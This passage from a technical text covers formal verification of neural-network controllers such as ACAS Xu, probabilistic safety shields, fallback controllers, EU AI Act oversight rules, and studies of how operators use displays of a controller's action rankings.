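The head-on property by itself guarantees very little about safety. A network that always turned the aircraft the wrong way would satisfy it, because the property only rules out the "clear of conflict" advisory. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will collide in less than a second unless they are at different heights. A strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. Engineers need to analyze the network together with the motion of both aircraft over many steps to show that the advisories prevent collisions. Katz and colleagues suggest this as future work.

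Katz and colleagues proved that one network always gives "strong right" the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Engineers can guarantee more of the ranking than this. Proving the complete order of five advisories would take four comparisons, one for each pair of neighbors in the ranking.

Even a complete guarantee wouldn't explain the ranking. The proof of the head-on property took an average of about 1,200 case splits per network, and a person who read them all would learn that no counterexample exists, but not which features of the encounter made a turn score better. *Prophecy* (2025) offers a partial explanation by extracting rules that lead to each ACAS Xu advisory, but the rules are stated in terms of neuron values in a middle layer, so someone would still have to work out what those neurons respond to.

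A ranking can have either a guarantee or an explanation without the other. For safety, the guarantee usually matters more, as long as it covers the right property. Explanations are most useful for choosing properties and investigating counterexamples.

A guarantee about the top action is also not enough for a controller that samples. In the first section's table, resetting the host is never the top action, but it has a probability of 0.34. An engineer would need to prove a limit on the probability. If some safe action's logit exceeds the unsafe action's logit by at least ln 99, or about 4.6, everywhere in a region, then at temperature 1 the unsafe action's probability there is at most 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. This is a linear comparison too, so the same solvers can check it. But a controller that decides every 30 seconds and stays in that region could still take the unsafe action about 29 times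 a day on average, so it would be better to stop sampling or block the action.

### What verifiers can handle now

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so some problems will probably always be slow to solve, but the tools have improved a great deal. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu set has 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas Reluplex had needed 50 hours for one of the ten ACAS Xu properties.

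The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower limits on the network's outputs over a whole region, similar to the quick estimate in the example above but tighter. If the limits are inconclusive, it splits the region or the ReLU units and tries again, running many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. It also supports convolutional layers for images, recurrent layers with memory, and transformers, the type of network behind language models.

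In the contest, a team lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a working counterexample. This rule makes sense outside contests too, because a counterexample is easy to check, while a proof depends on the solver's code being correct. Reluplex, for example, used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions do not guarantee protection against rounding errors.

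Some of the contest's tools address other gaps. CORA can analyze a network together with the system it controls, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance for some period. One of NNV's methods scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

When a controller violates a property on some inputs, an engineer will want to know how often this happens. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower limits on the probability of a violation and applies the method to the ACAS Xu networks. A competing method based on branching timed out on all of these tests. The limits depend on the assumed distribution of inputs, so they are only as reliable as the engineer's knowledge of which encounters occur in practice.

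The same paper describes "property 2" as a rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory, but in Katz and colleagues' list, property 2 requires that it not be the worst. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore read the inequality, not just the property's name.

### How a shield decides which actions to block

Proofs like these check a finished network, while a shield blocks actions that are too dangerous as the system runs. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) computes shields from a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The model only has to include what matters for safety.

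The computation starts with the risk of a state s, which is the probability of breaking the safety rule within the next h steps if the controller always acts as safely as possible. The risk of an action is then the average risk of the states it may lead to:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′|s, a) risk(s′, h − 1)

The shield permits the action if this is no higher than a limit ε that the user sets.

Suppose the shield's risk limit is 0.075, and a controller at a pumping station can keep pumping or slow down. If it keeps pumping, there is a 90% chance of reaching a state with a risk of 0.02 and a 10% chance of reaching one with a risk of 0.8. The risk of the action is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098, so the shield blocks it. Slowing down always leads to a state with a risk of 0.02, so the shield permits it.

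Rieder and colleagues call a state safe if every action is within the limit, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none are. In an unsafe state, the controller has already broken the rule. In a dangerous state, their shield permits only the least risky action, while other designs use a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing.

The limit applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't cap the risk of a whole run unless it is zero. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing an immediate accident, and the controller could act with no risk afterwards. The action's risk is 0.05, so a limit of 0.075 permits it. But the controller can choose it again. After 20 such choices, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even though the shield correctly allowed each one.

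The calculated risks also depend on the model. If the model underestimates how fast a tank fills, the shield will permit actions that let it overflow. A shield also needs the system's current state as an input. This would be a problem for the KTH agent that guards the water tanks, because it can only estimate where the intruder is.

### What blocking does to the probabilities

One way for a shield to block an action is to work like a mask and rescale the remaining probabilities:

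π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s)

where b runs over the permitted actions. Another way is to let the controller choose first and replace a forbidden choice with a fixed substitute. The table shows both for the invented defender from the first section, if a shield forbids doing nothing.

| Action | Network | Blocked and rescaled | Replaced by a full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
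| Reset host 1 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Reset tank 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Reset everything | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

An operator who saw only the rescaled numbers would think the network strongly favored resetting the host, even though it ranked doing nothing first. With a substitute, the action at the top of the list is the one the network ranked last.

As with a mask, the permitted actions keep their order and ratios, but the blocked action's probability is lost. If another network gave doing nothing a probability of 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 among the three resets in the same ratio as this one, the shielded probabilities would be identical. Engineers should therefore log the network's own probabilities, the list of permitted actions and the executed action separately. A rise in the total probability of the blocked actions over several weeks means that the network is proposing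 unsafe actions more often, even though the plant still looks safe.

### Making the shield understandable

A shield is often a huge table of states and permitted actions, so people may find it as hard to understand as the network. Rieder and colleagues summarize it with three kinds of tree, which a user can consult one after another:

1. A decision tree sorts the current state into safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe.
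2. A second tree covers only the states that ended up in the same branch, and shows which actions the shield permits there.
3. For a blocked action, a third tree shows the most likely ways in which it leads to an accident, even if the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards.

In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 meters. The second shows that only braking is permitted because the distance is less than 5 meters. If the user asks why the vehicle can't keep its speed, the third shows that the vehicle would move to position 5 and then hit the obstacle within two steps, even if it braked.

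The first two trees classify every state in the model correctly, whereas surrogates of a network usually disagree with the network in some states. Rieder and colleagues grow each tree until no errors remain, so the remaining question is its size. They tested the method on tasks including simulated highway driving with a required distance of 20 meters.

| Highway task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Nodes in the second tree, average |
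|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation helped most when the car could change its speed. When the speed was fixed, a single tree was already small enough to read.

The trees stay small partly because users can supply helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and left a user study to future work. The trees explain only which actions the shield permits. If the shield permits both accelerating and changing lanes, an explanation of why the car changed lanes has to come from the network.

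### When another controller should take over

A shield can also fail in situations its model doesn't cover, so a critical system needs a simpler controller or a safe action to fall back on when the learned controller is unreliable. The solar plant described earlier switched to its usual controller whenever the network's confidence was too low, which was reasonable because the network was well calibrated.

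Low confidence is a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs, though. In an earlier example, the log-ratio between resetting host 1 and doing nothing was −4 + 0.02x + 0.01y, where x and y were packet counts. Suppose the training data never contained more than 300 packets at the host, and a broken sensor reports x = 1,000 when y = 100. The log-ratio is then 17, so a reset is about 24 million times as probable as doing nothing. The network is extrapolating a pattern from its training data, and its confidence increases as the input moves further outside the range of that data.

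The system therefore needs a separate check on the input. The simplest check compares each measurement with the range engineers tested, but it misses unusual combinations of normal values. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded situations can catch some of these. Engineers can also train several networks with different random seeds and treat strong disagreement as a warning, though the networks may all make the same mistake. Engineers should test any of these checks with deliberate faults, such as failed sensors, and count the false alarms in normal operation. One false alarm per thousand decisions is about three a day for a controller that decides every 30 seconds.

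A reasonable order for these protections is:

1. If the sensors have failed or the input is outside the tested conditions, switch to the fallback.
2. Otherwise, find the actions that the shield permits. If none are within the risk limit, take the emergency action.
3. Use the network's choice among the permitted actions if its estimated chance of success is high enough. If not, use the fallback, subject to the same shield.

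The fallback controller needs separate safety evidence, because a conventional controller that works well in normal operation may fail if it takes over in the middle of a sharp turn. Engineers should test it from the states in which it would take over. They should also require conditions to stay normal for a while before the network regains control, because switching rapidly between two controllers can be worse than using either one alone.

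### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and two of its articles bear directly on action rankings. The AI Act's *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The AI Act's *Article 14* requires a design that people can effectively oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

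- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe a method, so it doesn't require a display of action probabilities. A display that led operators to read 0.77 as a measure of safety would hinder correct interpretation. One of the AI Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its rules, calls where appropriate for built-in limits that the system can't override, and a shield could serve as one.

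Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed both. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

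Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to civil aviation products or, since the 2026 amendment, to machinery, because both fall under Section B of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. For machinery, the Commission must adopt matching safety requirements that apply by August 2, 2028.

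The aviation rules are still being prepared. A concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, gives guidance on machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2). A proposed new issue adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that these specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and include supervised learning, which is how a network learns to copy a table such as the one for ACAS Xu. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, will extend the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

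In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. The evidence includes robustness tests, control of the training data, and monitoring in service. EASA treats explainability as a separate theme, covering the information that users and authorities need to understand the system's purpose and limits, but recommends considering these themes together.

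### A checklist of claims and evidence

All evidence in this table should come from the exact network, action rule and filters that will run in service. If engineers retrain the network or change a filter, they need to check which tests and proofs to repeat.

| Safety claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The controller takes this action about 34% of the time in this state | The running code's action rule, and logs of executed actions | The network's probabilities alone |
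| The higher-ranked action leads to better results | Forced-action rollouts from the same states | A large gap in probability |
| A confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of success | A calibration test against recorded successes and failures | High average performance |
| A certain action never comes first in a defined region | A formal proof for that region | Millions of tests without a failure |
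| A sampling controller almost never takes a certain action | A proven limit on its probability, or a block on the action | Proof that it never comes first |
| Small sensor errors don't change the top action | A robustness proof around each relevant input, or broad tests if a proof is impractical | A few noisy examples |
| The system avoids accidents over a whole run | Analysis of the controller and plant together, or enough realistic rollouts to limit the accident rate | A proof about single decisions |
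| The shield keeps risk acceptable | A validated model, and a calculation of risk over the whole run | A risk limit for each action |
| An explanation is faithful to the network | Correct predictions of what the network does when the input changes | Fluent text or a plausible heat map |
| A surrogate can stand in for the network as an explanation | Agreement in ordinary states and rare dangerous ones, and matching responses to changed inputs | High average agreement |
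| The fallback takes over in time and works | Tests with failed sensors and unfamiliar inputs, starting from the states where it would take over | Low confidence as the only trigger |
| Operators can interpret and override the controller | Trials in which operators face both correct and incorrect recommendations | A stop button and a manual |

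## Showing action rankings to human operators

A display can show a controller's action ranking accurately and still lead an operator to the wrong decision. Researchers have studied how people use these displays, mostly in games and driving simulators. They test whether viewers can describe or predict a controller's behavior, pick the better of two controllers, or take over at the right moment. A display that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

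### Understanding a controller

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent attacked one of four targets. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split each action's expected score by type of reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before seeing any explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

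People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The difference between these two groups accounted for about 12% of the variation in their scores. Across all participants, seeing reward bars accounted for about 5% of the variation, and seeing saliency maps for about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It had learned its action values while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units. The values still included the penalties for those accidents after exploration had stopped. Only eight people noticed that the agent predicted unwarranted penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

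At three decision points, however, people with both displays made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. The group with both displays also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Everyone had at least eight minutes per decision, much longer than the 30 seconds an operator supervising the KTH defender would have.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested videos of agents driving a car on a simulated highway. Each video showed the few steps after the agent's chosen action, with a red outline tracing where the car would have gone after its second-best action. Participants had to work out which rewards, such as those for high speed or changing lanes, mattered more to each agent.

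| Display | Correct answers, 115 people who used one display each | Correct answers, 49 people who used three displays each |
|---|---|---|
| Selected clips of the agent driving | 31% | not tested |
| Clips with the alternative outcome | 42% | 40% |
| Clips with reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Clips with both | 64% | 63% |

Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation on its own as better than guessing. But if every question had only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, and only the combination of explanations scored higher.

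In the second study, the combination worked best, but 53% of people ranked it last and 57% ranked the outcome videos first. In the first study, people who saw only the plain clips had the fewest correct answers but the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. Asking operators which display they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

### Choosing a controller and taking over

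In *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), people watched short clips of two Pac-Man agents and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. The HIGHLIGHTS program selected five clips around moments when the agent's action values differed most. Among 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random clips. For example, if 60% of choices were correct with random clips, about 78% would be correct with the selected ones.

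Clips from the start of the game were much worse, and were especially misleading in the comparison that should have been easiest. The best agent apparently took more risks early, so viewers mistook it for the weaker player. In a second experiment with 48 people, a version that avoided clips similar to one another improved the odds by a further factor of 4.2 on the hardest comparison.

Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, the selected clips made people more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it left out.

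Huang and colleagues studied a task closer to an operator's job, deciding when to take over from a controller. They either showed people a set of critical states in Pong or told them only that the controller "wins in 95% of cases", then asked all 72 participants when they would take control. People who saw the controller make a mistake in one of these states trusted it much less and chose to take over more often, including in one situation where little was at stake. Leaving out an important state, or including an unimportant one, had no significant effect on trust ratings. Almost half of the people who saw only correct behavior would still have taken over unnecessarily in a critical state.

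In a second study, 60 people judged two driving controllers with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. The weaker controller failed in a few simple traffic situations. People took over from the weaker controller significantly more often if they had seen ten critical states from each controller, but not if they had watched a minute of ordinary driving or seen randomly chosen states.

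People who saw the critical states were also less willing overall to take over from either controller in the situations where it mattered. This is good if the controller can handle the situation, but the weaker one couldn't always. A display can therefore help people tell two controllers apart and still make them trust both too much.

### Air traffic controllers

Professionals know their task far better than these participants did and have less time to read. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden advice on keeping aircraft apart. The simplest display showed the recommended heading as a line. Another added a diagram of the speeds and headings to avoid, and the most detailed also included a written explanation of the recommendation. The researchers separately varied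 whether the advice matched the controller's own habits, the group's habits or neither.

Matching the advice to controllers' habits affected how often they accepted it and how much they agreed with it. They responded more favorably when the advice kept aircraft about as far apart as they would have themselves. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, summarize the study as showing that controllers accepted personalized advice more readily than transparent advice.

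*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* describes earlier experiments in which human controllers received disguised replays of their own past solutions and rejected 25% of them, believing they came from a machine. This may reflect bias against automation, but people also solve the same problem differently on different days, so some controllers might have rejected the same advice from a colleague.

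Zou and Borst also describe a project that compared a bare recommendation, a heat map of the routes an algorithm had explored, and a step-by-step preview with alternatives. Controllers preferred the bare recommendation because they were short of time. They thought explanations would be useful in initial training and should be available but hidden during live work. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, likewise conclude that explanations aren't always necessary.

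In Zou and Borst's survey, controllers and drone experts considered transparency essential for managing drone traffic, especially when automation fails. In normal operation, they generally preferred operational information to engineering detail. Operators may have the least time to read during a failure, so they need to learn how to use an explanation before they depend on it.

The most recent study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), fits this pattern. Air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. One agent followed rules and the other used optimization, so neither had learned a policy. The display for each agent marked the other aircraft that had influenced a decision, which let controllers see that one agent was responding to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with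 a slower one, when the difference in speed was only 12 knots.

The optimizing agent also displayed its plans for every aircraft involved, which one commenter called "a lot to interpret". Understanding an agent didn't always make controllers trust it. They trusted it less when they could see that it was controlling badly, which is what a good display should achieve.

These results support Anderson and colleagues' finding that too much information hinders people. They don't overturn the evidence that explanations can improve understanding, because preferences and spoken comments don't measure whether people make better decisions. There is also little evidence on learned controllers in realistic work. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of such controllers only in simplified settings,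 such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Over-reliance and confidence figures

A display that persuades operators to accept more advice isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. With one display, operators accept 72 of the right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. With a more persuasive display, they accept 76 and 18. The acceptance rate rises from 86% to 94% and the number of misjudgments stays at 22, but four more wrong actions reach the plant. Researchers running trials therefore need to count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

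A confidence figure can help operators reject wrong advice only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. An overall success rate can't do this because it is the same for every decision. In Huang and colleagues' Pong study, people who knew only that the controller won 95% of its games tended to take over in critical states more often than people who had seen it handle similar states correctly. The win rate alone didn't show which situations the controller could handle.

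*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a hypothetical trial in London, considers two signals that change from moment to moment: the entropy of the policy and the critic's estimate of future reward. A sudden drop in the estimate might warn of trouble. The case study notes that a low estimate predicts less reward, not failure, and that engineers would have to check the estimate against real outcomes.

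Entropy needs the same check, since it also depends on how long the controller was trained and whether any actions are duplicates. A supervisor who treats low entropy as certainty could accept a bad recommendation more readily than if the display showed no entropy figure.

The case study also warns that people who supervise good automation gradually shift from controlling to watching, which makes them slower to notice mistakes. Explanations might keep operators involved, but reading them takes attention away from the traffic.

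None of these experiments gave people action probabilities alongside a mixture of right and wrong advice, so they did not test whether the probabilities help operators reject bad advice or make over-reliance worse.

### Should operators see the ranking?

The main argument for showing a ranking is that a single recommendation hides cases where two actions are about equally good. In those cases, an operator may have a reason to choose the second action that the controller can't observe, such as a technician working on one of the machines. Anderson and colleagues showed reward bars for every available action, and only the participants who saw them found the fault in the agent's values. Amitai and colleagues' participants also did best when they could compare the chosen action with an alternative in two ways.

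Ranking actions by probability may not show operators which decisions are close, because the controller can give very different probabilities to two equally good actions. Operators may also misread the percentages. People are used to seeing percentages as forecasts, so an operator who sees "62%" beside an action could reasonably take it to mean a 62% chance that the action will work.

Showing expected consequences avoids that misreading, since the figure can be labeled with the event it refers to. However, consequences alone are not enough. Amitai and colleagues' outcome videos were popular, but people who saw them without reward bars answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

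During live work, operators should probably see a short ranking of actions with tested outcomes, but without action probabilities. Engineers can keep the raw probabilities for training and for investigating incidents. Operators who don't have time to compare even two actions should get one recommendation and a way to see the rest.

### A display for three resets

The three hosts in Le and Stadler's water plant are two operator consoles and an engineering workstation. Suppose a supervisor has ordered a reset of one host, and an operator must decide which. All the figures below are invented. The simplest display would show the controller's probabilities:

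- Reset console 1: 62%
- Reset workstation: 31%
- Reset console 2: 7%

Showing operators the action rankings takes almost no work, because the network already produces the probabilities. But the software shows only the three resets and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. In the full output, the resets had 31%, 15.5% and 3.5%, and doing nothing had 45%, so the operator can't see that doing nothing had the highest probability.

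The display can replace the percentages with "controller's order among host resets" and add "first choice overall: do nothing". An engineer has to know the full action list and every mask or filter to write these labels correctly. If the controller always takes its top action, even the label "chosen 62% of the time" would be false.

The operator wants to know what each reset is likely to achieve. An engineer can define an event, such as both tanks working normally for the next ten minutes, and use forced-action rollouts to estimate its probability after each reset. With 1,000 rollouts per reset, the estimates might be 91% for console 1, 93% for the workstation and 64% for console 2.

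The margin of error on the difference between 91% and 93% is about 2.4 points, so the test can't show which of the top two actions is better. The raw probabilities had made console 1 look like the clear choice. The operator can therefore decide on other grounds, for instance by leaving the workstation alone if an engineer is in the middle of a job on it.

Ten minutes is 20 steps, so the three resets need 60,000 simulated steps. At the speed of Le and Stadler's training runs, this would take about 43 seconds, longer than the 30 seconds between decisions. The plant would need a faster simulator, fewer rollouts, stored results from similar situations, or a separate model that predicts the outcomes.

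The operator will probably want to know why console 1 ranks above the workstation. The display could give one contrastive reason: "Traffic between console 1 and the office network has jumped. With normal traffic there, the workstation would rank first." An engineer can check this by running the defender with normal traffic counts and confirming that the order changes. The reason should appear next to the ranking because it explains how the controller ranked the actions. Next to the outcome figures, it would look like evidence that console 1 is the better choice.

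| Host to reset | Controller's order | Both tanks normal for 10 minutes, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Console 1 | 1 | 91% (89–93%) |
| Workstation | 2 | 93% (91–95%) |
| Console 2 | 3 | 64% (61–67%) |

Text below the table would explain that the controller's first choice overall was to do nothing, that the test can't distinguish between the top two resets, and why console 1 ranks first. If the current input falls outside the tested conditions, the display should remove the outcome figures, since the old percentages could mislead operators as badly as raw probabilities.

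The plant should then compare this display with a bare recommendation, using operators who receive both right and wrong advice under normal time pressure. Suppose operators accept 70% of wrong recommendations with the bare version and 50% with the new display. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial needs about 90 wrong recommendations per display. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each display needs 900 recommendations in total, or 50 operators handling 18 each, as Westin and colleagues' controllers did. The trial would need more operators if each operator's responses tend to be similar. Making more of the advice wrong would shorten the trial, but it would also teach operators to distrust the controller more than they would in service.
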